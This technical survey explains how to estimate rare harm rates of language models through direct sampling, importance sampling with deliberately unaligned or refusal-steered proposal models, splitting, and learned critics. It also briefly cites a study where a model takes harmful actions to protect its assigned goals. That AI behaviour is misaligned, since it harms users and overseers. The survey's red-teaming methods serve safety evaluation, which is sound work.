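# Estimating how rarely language models cause harm: learned critics, sampling and off-policy estimators

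## What a rare harm rate is and what can estimate it

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, which makes harmful responses rare but not impossible. The harm rate is the probability that a response is harmful. For a safety-trained model, it may be one in ten thousand or one in a million.

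Rates that small matter because language models answer so many queries. At a million queries a day, a harm with a probability of one in a million per query should occur about once a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one occurrence on any given day. Present volumes are much larger. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts the use of language models at billions of queries a day. At two billion queries a day, the same harm would occur about 2,000 times a day. A developer who checks 10,000 responses before release has a 99% chance of seeing no instance of it.

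### Rare prompts and rare responses

A harm rate needs a stated distribution of prompts. Write $x$ for a prompt, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution it comes from, and $y$ for the finished response. The policy, $\pi$, is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Let $h(x,y)$ equal 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. Then the harm rate is

$$R \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,Q(x)\,\big], \qquad Q(x) \;=\; \Pr_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h(x,y)=1\big].$$

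The inner quantity, $Q(x)$, is the harm rate for one fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues call it query risk. The outer average is over prompts, so a model's harm rate depends on the distribution of prompts. A benchmark of dangerous requests and a day of ordinary traffic give different rates, and both can be correct.

Harm can be rare across prompts or across responses to the same prompt. For example, two models could both have a harm rate of one in 10,000. Model A always responds harmfully to one prompt in 10,000 and never to the rest, while model B has a query risk of one in 10,000 on every prompt. A developer who finds a prompt that makes model A fail can reproduce the failure and train against it, but no prompt makes model B fail reliably. A test that draws 10,000 prompts and takes one response to each will find one harmful response on average for either model, so it cannot distinguish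 them.

Researchers have studied each source of rarity almost in isolation. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies small models that always output their most probable token. A given input therefore either always produces the target token or never does, and the only randomness is in which input is drawn. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the prompt, so the only randomness is in the model's sampling.

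Real chat models mix the two. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always took its most probable token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. When they sampled 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% produced at least one. Query risk also depends on wording. They estimated the same model's query risk at about one in eight million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and at 28% for the worst of 25 innocent rewordings. The smaller figure is uncertain because 10,000 responses are too few to confirm it. Even so, if query risk varies this much between versions of one question, a few prompts can account for most of the harm rate, and an estimate that misses them will be far too low.

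### Generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, describes problems in terms of states, actions and rewards. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines these terms for text. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The action is the next token, and taking it appends that token to the state. The reward is zero until the last token, when the whole response receives a single score.

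Harm fits the same scheme, with the label $h$ as the score at the end. A partial response has no label of its own. What it does have is a probability of ending in harm:

$$C(x, y_{1:t}) \;=\; \Pr_{\pi}\big[h(x,y)=1 \,\big|\, x,\, y_{1:t}\big],$$

where $y_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ tokens. A critic is a learned function that predicts this quantity. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, work with its mirror image, the probability of a safe finish, so the harm critic is one minus their value function.

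The true value of $C$ is the query risk before the first token and either 0 or 1 after the last. In between, each value is the average of the possible next values, weighted by the probability of each next token, so the expected change at every step is zero.

An example with invented numbers shows how the value moves. A user asks for a phishing email, and the query risk is 0.0001. The first word is nearly always "I", the start of a refusal, and the value falls to 0.00002. Four times in 10,000 the first word is "Sure", and the value rises to 0.2. (The weighted average of the two is still 0.0001.) After "Sure", the next word is "here" a quarter of the time, which raises the value to 0.74; any other word lowers it to 0.02. Responses that start with "Sure" carry four fifths of the risk, although they make up only four in 10,000 responses. If a critic gives "Sure" a value of 0.1 instead of the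 true 0.2, the query risk it implies is 40% too low, and its training data will contain very few responses that could correct the error.

Single tokens can change the probability of harm this much in real models. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) inserted one token that stood for either a harmful choice or a refusal, then had the model issue a command. The model issued the harmful command about 98% of the time after the harmful token and about 3% of the time after the refusal token. If the model picked the harmful token only once in a thousand times, it would still act harmfully in slightly more than 3% of cases, and nearly all of those cases would begin with a refusal. A critic that predicted no harm after a refusal token would therefore miss almost the entire harm rate.

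### Judges, cost models and critics

Judges and cost models are easy to confuse with critics. A judge is a person or classifier that labels a finished response as harmful or not. A cost model also scores finished responses, but on a graded scale. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a chat model under a safety constraint. Its cost model learns from human labels and comparisons to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. These scores are not probabilities, and their average is not a harm rate. If one response in ten scores +5 and the rest score −5, the average is −4, which is well within the harmless range even though the harm rate is 10%.

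A critic estimates how likely a response is to turn out harmful, while a judge classifies text that has already been written. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) illustrates this with the opening "To build a bomb, first you must". A detector that looks for a violation in the text so far may find none, but a good critic's output is high because the likely continuations are harmful. Conversely, harmful responses often open with "I" or "The", and those words are not unsafe. A critic also differs from a prompt classifier because it predicts the outcome of the response. The predictor in *ForeSight* (2026) uses the model's internal state after the first token to predict the label of the finished response, so a dangerous request that the model reliably refuses should get a low score.

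A judge can supply the critic's labels. *ProbGuard* (2026), for example, samples many continuations of a partial response, has a judge label each finished response, and estimates $C$ as the fraction labelled unsafe.

Each scorer has its own way of going wrong:

- A judge misreads the text in front of it. When human annotators checked 500 of a judge's labels for *SARSteer* (2025), they found 43 safe responses that the judge had called unsafe and 3 unsafe ones that it had missed.
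- A cost model can give a response the wrong sign. It can also get the sign right and the size wrong, which shifts the average cost that a training run tries to hold below its limit.
- A critic gets a probability wrong, and no single response can expose the mistake. A forecast of 0.2 followed by a harmless ending is not an error. Only many continuations of similar partial responses can show whether 0.2 was right.

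A critic also inherits the errors of the judge that labelled its training data. It can go out of date too, because $C$ is specific to one policy, and further training of that policy changes the true values the critic is supposed to predict. A judge's label for a given text, by contrast, stays valid whichever model wrote the text.

### Bias, variance and relative error

The bias of an estimator is the gap between its average estimate, over many repetitions, and the true value. Its variance measures how much the estimates scatter from one repetition to the next. Suppose the true harm rate is one in 100,000 and a tester counts harms in 1,000 responses. About 99 times in 100, the tester finds no harms and estimates a rate of zero. Otherwise the tester usually finds one harm and estimates a rate of 0.001, which is a hundred times too high. The average over all repetitions is exactly right, so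 the bias is zero, but no single estimate is useful. By contrast, averaging a critic's scores over a million prompts gives nearly the same figure on every repetition. If that figure is five times too high, scoring another million prompts will not correct it, because more data reduces variance but not bias.

For rare events the size of an error means little until one divides it by the true rate. The result is the relative error. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, judge estimates by this standard because an estimate of a tiny probability is only meaningful if its error is small next to that probability. (They reserve the term itself for the standard deviation divided by the mean.)

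An absolute error of 0.001 turns a harm rate of 10% into 10.1%, a relative error of 1%, which would not change any sensible decision. The same error turns a rate of one in 100,000 (0.00001) into 0.00101. At a million queries a day, that estimate predicts about 1,010 harms a day when 10 occur.

Absolute error can also make a useless critic look accurate. At this rate, a critic that outputs zero for every prompt is off by only 0.00001 on average, but its relative error is 100%. An underestimate can't have a larger relative error than that, while an overestimate can have a far larger one, so relative error alone is a poor guide to which mistake is worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms and sends auditors to the wrong place. In its experiments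 on small models, the ranking of the estimators depended on how heavily the score penalized underestimates.

### Three families of estimator

Direct sampling, also called Monte Carlo, is the obvious method. The tester draws responses from the model under test, has a judge label them, and reports the harmful fraction. The estimate is unbiased apart from the judge's mistakes, and the tester needs no access to the model's internals. But the number of responses needed for a given relative error grows roughly in inverse proportion to the harm rate. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 responses per prompt as their reference, and they report that even this many gave less reliable estimates for the prompts with the lowest risk.

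Importance sampling draws responses from a distribution in which harm is more common, then reweights them to estimate the original model's harm rate. The tester builds a proposal model, usually a less safe version of the model under test, and collects harmful responses from it. The tester then weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Angell and colleagues make their proposal by shifting the model's internal activations away from refusal, while Yang and colleagues change the model's parameters. Both methods need token probabilities from the original model and the proposal, which an outside tester of a commercial system may not have. The method also requires coverage, meaning that the proposal can produce every kind of harm the original can. If the proposal almost never produces some kind of harm, the sample will usually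 miss it and give no sign that it is missing.

The third approach evaluates a critic once per prompt instead of sampling thousands of responses, then averages the critic's outputs to estimate the harm rate. Without a correction, this is called a plug-in estimate. A critic can also evaluate an unfinished response, which is impossible when counting completed harms. Einbinder and colleagues use theirs to reject tokens that make a safe ending too unlikely. But the critic's average error carries over directly into the reported rate, and Yang and colleagues explain why that error is hard to remove. Computing the true value exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, and even GPT-2 Small has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses. Learning the value from ordinary samples is hard for the same reason that counting harms is, because at a rate of one in a million only one training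 response in a million is harmful. A critic trained on fewer responses than that can be accurate only if the more common harms and near misses in its data resemble the rare harm closely enough for it to generalise.

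## Theory of direct and reweighted sampling

### How many responses a count needs

Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent responses and counts the harmful ones. Write $p$ for the probability that a response is harmful. If every response answers a freshly drawn prompt, $p$ is the harm rate $R$; if they all answer the same prompt, it is the query risk $Q(x)$. A single label equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent labels has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

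$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

The tester should expect to see $np$ harms, so precision depends almost entirely on the number of harms observed. A hundred harms give a relative standard error of 10%. Collecting that many takes about a million responses when $p = 10^{-4}$, and Owen (2018) calculates in *Monte Carlo* that it takes $10^{11}$ when $p = 10^{-9}$.

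A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests, and it usually extends about two standard errors each way. An interval of plus or minus 10% of the rate therefore needs nearly four times as many responses as a standard error of 10% of the rate. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculate that this interval takes 3.8 million responses when $p = 10^{-4}$. They recommend a margin between 10% and 50% of the rate, and a 40% margin takes 240,000 responses. But the tester has to guess $p$ to plan the test. If the true rate is one in a million, 240,000 responses will contain no harm about four times in five.

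### What zero harms shows

The simplest confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. When the sample contains no harms, the estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero, even though the true rate may be higher.

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, gave a better construction, which keeps every value of $p$ compatible with the count. The upper limit is the $p$ at which a count at or below the observed one has probability 2.5%, and the lower limit is the $p$ at which a count at or above it has that probability. If the count is zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit solves $(1-p)^n = 0.025$, which gives $p = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, or about $3.7/n$.

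A tester who cares only about the upper limit can put the whole 5% error probability on that side. If none of the $n$ samples is harmful, the limit is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this limit is about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use the rule, for $n$ above 30, whenever they read of an operation with no recorded complications.

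By the rule of three, 10,000 harmless responses show that the rate of harm is below 3 in 10,000, which still allows almost 300 harms a day at a million queries a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million responses without a harm. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about a self-driving car that is worth deploying only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. The manufacturer would have to drive it at least that far to be reasonably confident, and the rule of three raises the distance to 300 million miles without an accident.

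The limit depends on what the tester sampled. Ten thousand responses to one prompt bound the query risk of that prompt only. A hundred responses to each of a hundred prompts are not 10,000 independent draws. If harm is concentrated in a few prompts that always fail, the test is equivalent to a hundred draws, and the upper limit is 3%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is also conservative. According to McGrath and Burke, it needs about 40% more samples than the simpler intervals for a 40% margin of error. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) computed it for a single prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how often unlikely tokens appear. They saw no harmful responses at 0.7, so the lower limit stayed at zero, but at 1.0 they saw four and the limits jumped.

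Nazeri and colleagues' own method gives a positive lower bound on the query risk without relying on confidence levels. The tester can compute a response's exact probability by multiplying its token probabilities, then add up the probabilities of all the different harmful responses that a search has found. This sum cannot exceed the query risk, however the search found the responses. But the bound may be far too low, because any one long response is extremely improbable. Nazeri and colleagues reduce this problem by treating harm as irreversible. Once a partial response is harmful, all of its continuations count as harmful, so the search can stop there and include their total probability in the sum.

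### Reweighting samples from another model

Write $q$ for the proposal model. The reweighting in importance sampling follows from multiplying and dividing by the same quantity:

$$p \;=\; \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,h(x,y) \;=\; \sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,h(x,y) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[w(y)\,h(x,y)\big],$$

where $w(y) = \pi(y\mid x)/q(y\mid x)$ is the importance weight. The last expression is an average over the proposal's responses. A tester can therefore draw $n$ responses from $q$, give each harmful one its weight and each harmless one zero, and take the mean. Each term has expectation $p$, so the mean does too, and the estimate is unbiased at any sample size.

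Suppose $p$ is $10^{-4}$ and the proposal makes every harmful response 5,000 times as likely, so half of its responses are harmful. Each harmful response then has a weight of 0.0002. A thousand draws contain about 500 harmful responses, and the estimate is $500 \times 0.0002 / 1000 = 10^{-4}$, with a relative standard error of about 3%. Direct sampling would need ten million responses to match that.

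The derivation requires $q$ to give a positive probability to every harmful response that $\pi$ can produce, a condition called coverage. If $q$ gives some of them zero probability, the sum omits them and the estimate is too low by exactly their contribution to $p$. Language models normally give every token some probability, so coverage is easy to meet, although software that discards unlikely tokens before sampling can break it. In practice, the difficulty comes from harmful responses that $q$ can produce but very rarely does.

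Suppose that half of the harm in the same example is of a second kind, which the proposal produces only once in a million responses. In 999 tests out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 responses contains none of this kind. The estimate is then near 0.00005, half the true value, with a small standard error, and nothing in the sample reveals the mistake. In the remaining test, one such response appears with a weight of 50, and the estimate is about 0.05, 500 times too high. The average over all 1,000 tests is still correct.

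Some proposals are better than others, and the best one has a simple form. Let

$$q^*(y\mid x) \;=\; \frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,h(x,y)}{p}.$$

This distribution is the tested model conditioned on harm. It produces only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Every weight then equals $p$, so the estimate has no variance and one draw is enough. However, the formula for this distribution contains $p$, which is unknown. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) call this problem obvious in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*.

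For text, the perfect proposal can also be written token by token. It multiplies the tested model's probability for each token by $C$ after the token divided by $C$ before it, where $C$ is the probability of ending in harm. A critic that estimated $C$ exactly would therefore be enough to construct the perfect proposal. In the phishing example of the previous section, "Sure" had a probability of 0.0004 and raised $C$ from 0.0001 to 0.2, so the perfect proposal would open with "Sure" with probability $0.0004 \times 0.2/0.0001 = 0.8$.

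Uesato and colleagues prove that when the tester can choose the prompts but not the responses, it is best to draw prompts in proportion to their ordinary frequency times the square root of their query risk. If two prompts are equally common in ordinary traffic and one has a hundred times the query risk of the other, it should be drawn ten times as often. Drawing in proportion to the query risk itself would select too few low-risk prompts, and the rare harms they produce would get large weights in the estimate.

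### Why weights fail on long text

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its weight is a product as well:

$$w(y) \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{1:t-1})}{q(y_t\mid x, y_{1:t-1})}.$$

Small differences between the two models compound. The logarithm of the weight is a sum of $T$ terms, one per token. If the terms are independent with standard deviation 0.1, the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%. The log-weight then has standard deviation $s = 0.1\sqrt{T}$, which is 1 after 100 tokens and 3 after 900. A sum of many such terms is roughly normal, so the weight is roughly lognormal.

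The usual gauge of the damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative:

$$n_e \;=\; \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For lognormal weights with log-mean $m$ and log standard deviation $s$, the average weight is $e^{m+s^2/2}$ and the average squared weight is $e^{2m+2s^2}$. The effective share of the samples, $n_e/n$, is therefore about $e^{2m+s^2}/e^{2m+2s^2} = e^{-s^2}$. This share is 37% at $s=1$ but about 0.01% at $s=3$, where 10,000 responses give an effective sample size of roughly one.

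Harmless responses contribute zero to a harm estimate, so only the weights of harmful responses matter. If a share $a$ of the proposal's responses are harmful and the logarithms of their weights are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the relative variance of the estimate from $n$ samples is $(e^{s^2}/a - 1)/n$. The table gives values for $a = 0.5$.

| Log-weight standard deviation $s$ | Length at which $s$ reaches this value | Effective share | Responses needed for a 10% relative standard error |
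|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% | 100 |
| 1 | 100 tokens | 37% | 440 |
| 2 | 400 tokens | 1.8% | 11,000 |
| 3 | 900 tokens | 0.01% | 1.6 million |

Direct sampling needs a million responses when $p$ is $10^{-4}$. At $s=3$, importance sampling from a model that is harmful half the time needs more than that. When $p$ is $10^{-6}$, direct sampling needs 100 million responses, and the same importance sampling needs about 60 times fewer.

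A tester may not notice the problem. At $s=3$, half of the total weight belongs to about one harmful response in 740, so a sample with 100 harmful responses will probably contain none of these heavily weighted ones. The estimate will then be too low, and the effective sample size will look better than it should because it is computed from the same incomplete sample. Variance is a harsh measure because very rare, very large weights dominate it. Owen cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that uses typical error instead. By that measure, the required number of samples is generally about the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. This divergence also adds up over tokens, so the required number still grows exponentially with length.

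Weights can become very uneven even when each is a product of only a few factors. An example in Owen's lectures is estimating the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random duration, which normally takes about 18 days, will take more than 70. Quadrupling the average duration of all ten tasks produced plenty of late projects, but it made the weights so uneven that 10,000 samples had an effective size of 4.9 and one sample carried 43% of the weight. Quadrupling the average duration of only the four tasks that determine the finishing date gave an estimate of 0.000032, with a variance about 1,200 times lower than that of direct sampling.

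For text too, the proposal should differ from the tested model only where the difference leads to harm. Angell and colleagues apply this by letting the unsafe model write the opening tokens and then switching back to the tested model. After the switch, every token's probability ratio is exactly 1, so later tokens add nothing to the spread of the weights. This works well when the opening determines whether the response is harmful. If the tested model often refuses after the switch, harm will still be uncommon in the sample.

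### Self-normalised weights and mixtures

Sometimes a tester knows the two probabilities only up to a constant factor. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, for example, favour text with extreme readability scores by multiplying each response's probability by an exponential function of its score. The result needs rescaling to sum to 1, and nobody can compute the scale exactly. Self-normalised importance sampling avoids unknown constants by dividing by the sum of the weights:

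$$\hat p \;=\; \frac{\sum_i w(y_i)\,h(x,y_i)}{\sum_i w(y_i)}.$$

Any constant factor cancels. The estimate is slightly biased, but the bias vanishes as the sample grows. A larger drawback is that the proposal must cover refusals as well as harms, because the denominator has to represent all of the tested model's responses. A fully jailbroken proposal that never refuses is therefore a poor choice here, even if its harmful responses are ideal. Owen shows that the best proposal for this estimator puts half of its samples in the rare event, and that the estimator's variance cannot approach zero. The relative standard error is at least about $2/\sqrt{n}$, so a 10% error takes at least about 400 responses. A tester who has the actual token probabilities of both models can avoid these limitations.

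Another precaution is to mix the tested model into the proposal. The tester draws the whole response from the tested model with probability $\alpha$, and from $q$ otherwise. Each response then has at least $\alpha$ times its probability under the tested model, so no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$, which is 10 when $\alpha = 0.1$. Owen calls this a defensive mixture, after Hesterberg. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate is never much worse than direct sampling with a tenth as many responses, but this guarantee is weak for rare harms. In the earlier example, where the proposal almost never produced the second kind of harm, a sample of 1,000 from this mixture would still miss that kind more than 99% of the time.

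The cap on the weight depends on the level at which the two models are mixed. Angell and colleagues mix the models' probabilities at every token. This ensures formal coverage, but the cap of $1/\alpha$ then applies to each token's ratio, so the cap on the weight over $T$ tokens is $(1/\alpha)^T$. Even with $\alpha = 0.5$, that exceeds a thousand after ten tokens.

Mixtures can also combine several proposals, one for each kind of harm. Owen mentions an electrical grid with about 5,000 ways to fail, each with its own component in the mixture. The method covers only the failures someone has thought of.

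### Splitting

Splitting samples only from the tested model, so it has no ratios to multiply. Like importance sampling, it dates from the 1950s, and *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. It reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If harm requires passing levels 1 to 4 in order, then $p$ is the probability of reaching level 1, times the probability of reaching level 2 from there, and so on.

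Take a response of 400 tokens and a score that measures how close a partial response is to harm. Suppose a tenth of partial responses pass the first level by token 100, a tenth of those pass the second by token 200, and the pattern continues until the fourth level, which is harm itself. The procedure is:

1. Draw the first 100 tokens of 1,000 responses. About 100 of them pass level 1, so record the fraction 0.1.
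2. Discard the other 900 and copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 again.
3. Continue every copy independently for another 100 tokens. Copies of the same text drift apart because each token is a fresh random draw.
4. Repeat for the remaining levels and multiply the four fractions: $0.1^4 = 10^{-4}$.

In the ideal case, where all survivors of a level have the same chance of reaching the next, the relative variance is about $4 \times 9/1000$, which gives a relative standard error of 19%. Splitting uses as many tokens here as 1,000 complete responses. With that many tokens, direct sampling would find no harm 90% of the time. A relative standard error of 10% takes 3,600 responses with splitting and a million with direct sampling.

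For a given number of levels, the variance is lowest when each level has the same conditional probability. With very many levels, the relative variance falls towards $-\ln(p)/N$, where $p$ is the probability being estimated and $N$ is the number of samples kept at each stage. With 1,000 samples and $p = 10^{-4}$, that gives a relative standard error of just under 10%. If no sample passes a level, the procedure stops and returns zero (*Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting*, 2022). Adaptive versions set the levels during the run by removing the $k$ lowest-scoring samples and replacing them with new ones that score higher. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset prove in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) that the resulting estimate is unbiased for any $k$, provided that the replacements come from exactly the right conditional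 distribution.

The classical method assumes that a process passes every lower level before it reaches the rare event, as rising water does before it tops a dam. Text doesn't satisfy this assumption, because a response can read like a refusal for 300 tokens and then turn harmful. The procedure above would discard that response at the first level, and the estimate would leave out its share of $p$.

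A variant called the weighted ensemble avoids this loss. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start $N$ responses with a weight of $1/N$ each. At each checkpoint they sort the partial responses into groups by how promising they look. From each group they draw its allotted number of copies, with replacement and in proportion to weight, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies. If 2 of 1,000 partial responses look promising and each group is allotted 500 copies, those 2 become 500 copies with a weight of 0.000004 each, and the other 998 become 500 copies with a total weight of 0.998. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that end in harm.

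Because every group keeps its total weight, the estimate is unbiased for any way of grouping. Bad grouping only raises the variance. Liu and colleagues trace that variance to two causes. Partial responses in the same group differ in their true probability of ending in harm, and a better guide would reduce these differences. The tokens between checkpoints are also random, and even a perfect guide cannot eliminate the variance this adds. For example, if harm depends on the response opening with "Sure", which has a probability of 4 in 10,000, then 1,000 sampled first tokens will include no "Sure" about two times in three, leaving no promising partial response to copy. Splitting works best when the risk builds up over many tokens.

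### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds a proposal for importance sampling by repeated fitting. It searches a parameterized family of proposals for the member closest to the perfect proposal $q^*$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This amounts to choosing the parameters that maximize the average log-probability of the harmful samples, with each sample weighted by its importance weight.

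The fit needs harmful samples, and at first there are hardly any. De Boer and colleagues consider a direct fit useful only if the event's probability is at least about $10^{-5}$. For rarer events, they set temporary, easier targets. The tester draws 1,000 samples, treats the highest-scoring tenth as if they were the event, and fits the proposal to them. The new proposal produces higher scores, so the top tenth of the next batch is closer to the real target. Once the top tenth passes the real threshold, the tester fits the proposal one last time and uses it for ordinary importance sampling.

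One example is a small network with five links of random length, where the event is a shortest path longer than 2. The temporary target for path length rose from 0.575 to 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and finally 2. A final run of 100,000 samples gave a probability of 0.0000134 with a relative error of 3%. To reach the same precision, direct sampling needed 100 million samples and about 2,000 times as much computing time.

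The method can also fit one kind of event and miss another. Owen tests it on a pair of random numbers, where the event is that either one exceeds 6. The fitted proposal moves towards one of the two cases, and the estimate is about half the true value. This is the same coverage failure as before, but caused by the fitting procedure itself.

Angell and colleagues use a cross-entropy fit to choose three settings: how strongly to steer the model towards harm, how much of the tested model to mix in, and when to switch back to it. They don't need temporary targets because their candidate proposals are already unsafe enough to produce harmful responses.

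### When the only signal is yes or no

Splitting and the full cross-entropy method both need a score that separates a near miss from an ordinary refusal. A judge that answers only yes or no gives every harmless response a score of zero. If 1,000 responses contain no harm, the top tenth is an arbitrary 100 refusals, and fitting a proposal to them does not make it more likely to produce harm. Splitting then has only one level, harm, and reduces to direct sampling. Uesato and colleagues left both methods out of their experiments for this reason. Their simulated humanoid fell once in 110,000 attempts, and they expected the cross-entropy method to need well over 300,000 attempts to fit a good proposal, more than the humanoid's entire training.

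A graded judge is of limited help in splitting. Angell and colleagues' judge has only five possible scores and grades finished responses, whereas splitting has to rank unfinished ones. The score must also rise along the paths that lead to harm. A refusal that explains in detail why a request is dangerous could score higher than the single word "Sure", although "Sure" is far more likely to end in harm.

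Researchers have found other sources of signal. Yang and colleagues keep the yes-or-no label as the definition of the event but train the proposal on a separate, smooth score that only has to guide it towards the event. Because the importance weights correct for the proposal, an imperfect score makes the estimate noisier without biasing it, as long as coverage holds. Uesato and colleagues learn from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often. This works only if they fail in the same ways as the final version.

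## Theory of learned critics for rare events

Splitting and importance sampling both work best when guided by $C$, the probability that a partial response ends in harm. A learned critic $\hat C$ can replace $C$ as the guide, or a tester can report the critic's average output as a plug-in estimate. How well either approach works depends on how the critic was trained.

### Training on outcomes or on the next prediction

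The direct way to train a critic is on final outcomes. The trainer samples complete responses, has a judge label them, and adjusts the critic to reduce

$$\big(\hat C(x,y_{1:t}) - h(x,y)\big)^2$$

at every position $t$. Reinforcement learning calls this Monte Carlo training. The label is a fair target, because its average over all continuations is $C$, but a single label is very noisy. When harm is rare, nearly every label is also zero.

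Temporal-difference learning compares each prediction with the next one instead. It reduces

$$\big(\hat C(x,y_{1:t}) - \hat C(x,y_{1:t+1})\big)^2,$$

treating the later prediction as fixed, and uses the label only at the last token. This works because each true value is the average of the possible next values. Information about harm enters at the end of the response and spreads backwards over repeated passes. Errors in later predictions spread backwards too. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), temporal-difference learning converges to the correct values, under suitable conditions, when every state has its own entry in a table. Outside that setting it can diverge. Outcome training avoids divergence but is often much less efficient.

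Temporal-difference learning gains efficiency by sharing data. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, give the example of a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Some visitors to each version click through to the same checkout page, and a few of those buy. With invented numbers, suppose each version gets 1,000 visitors, 5% of them click, and 2% of those who click buy. Each version then makes about one sale, so a direct estimate of its sales rate has a relative standard error of about 100%. Temporal-difference learning instead multiplies each version's own click rate by a purchase rate estimated from all 5,000 checkout visits, which reduces the relative standard error to about 17%.

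Cheikhi and Russo prove how large this gain is for a process with a finite number of states. They consider the fraction of paths reaching a later state $s'$ that went through an earlier state $s$. With enough data, the mean squared error of temporal-difference learning divided by that of outcome training equals the average of this fraction over the later states, with more weight on those that are visited often and contribute more noise. This ratio is close to 0 when most of the evidence about what follows $s$ comes from paths that never visited $s$, and it is 1 when all of it comes from paths through $s$. In a simulation with five states per step and 120 steps, temporal-difference learning had about a fifth of the error of outcome training.

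### An exponential gap for some Markov chains

For rare events the gain can be much larger. In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) study a Markov chain (a process whose next state depends only on its current one) with $n$ states in a row. At each step the chain stays put or moves to a neighbouring state, and it tends to linger at either end and in the middle. They estimate, among other quantities, the probability that the chain reaches the far end before the near end. If the chain starts one step from the near end, their transition formula gives a probability of about 1 in 120 when $n=20$ and about 3 in 10 million when $n=80$.

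Direct sampling has to run the chain until it reaches one end. It needs many runs because the event is rare, and a run that gets stuck in the middle can take exponentially many steps. Least-squares temporal differences (LSTD) needs only single steps. For each state, it records how often the chain moved to each neighbour. It then sets the value of the far end to 1 and the near end to 0, and solves for the other values so that each is the average of its neighbours' values, weighted by how often the chain moved to them.

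LSTD works here because the rare event is made up of common steps. From any interior state, the chain moves to each neighbour with probability at least 13%, however large $n$ is. These probabilities are easy to measure, so the data need not contain a complete instance of the event.

Cheng and Weare prove the result for a wider class of chains. They assume that:

- the recorded steps start from every state with probability at least $\alpha/n$;
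- steps with probability at least $c$ connect every interior state to every other state, where $c$ doesn't shrink as $n$ grows;
- the probability of jumping a distance $d$ along those connections is at most $\kappa e^{-\beta d^2}$.

If $\sigma^2/M$ is the variance of the estimate from a large number $M$ of recorded steps, and $u$ is the probability being estimated, then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{u^2} \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{\alpha}\,e^{(\ln c)^2/\beta}\,n^3 .$$

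The data needed for a given relative error therefore grows no faster than $n^3$, even when direct sampling needs exponentially many steps. The experiments used $10n^3$ steps (about five million at $n=80$), and LSTD's relative error grew more slowly than the bound.

The assumption about starting states is essential. In these experiments, Cheng and Weare started equally often from every interior state. When they chose starting states in proportion to how often the chain visits them, the relative variance of LSTD grew exponentially too. At $n=80$ the equations usually had no solution, because some states were missing from the data. LSTD therefore needs data from runs started in states that the chain rarely reaches on its own.

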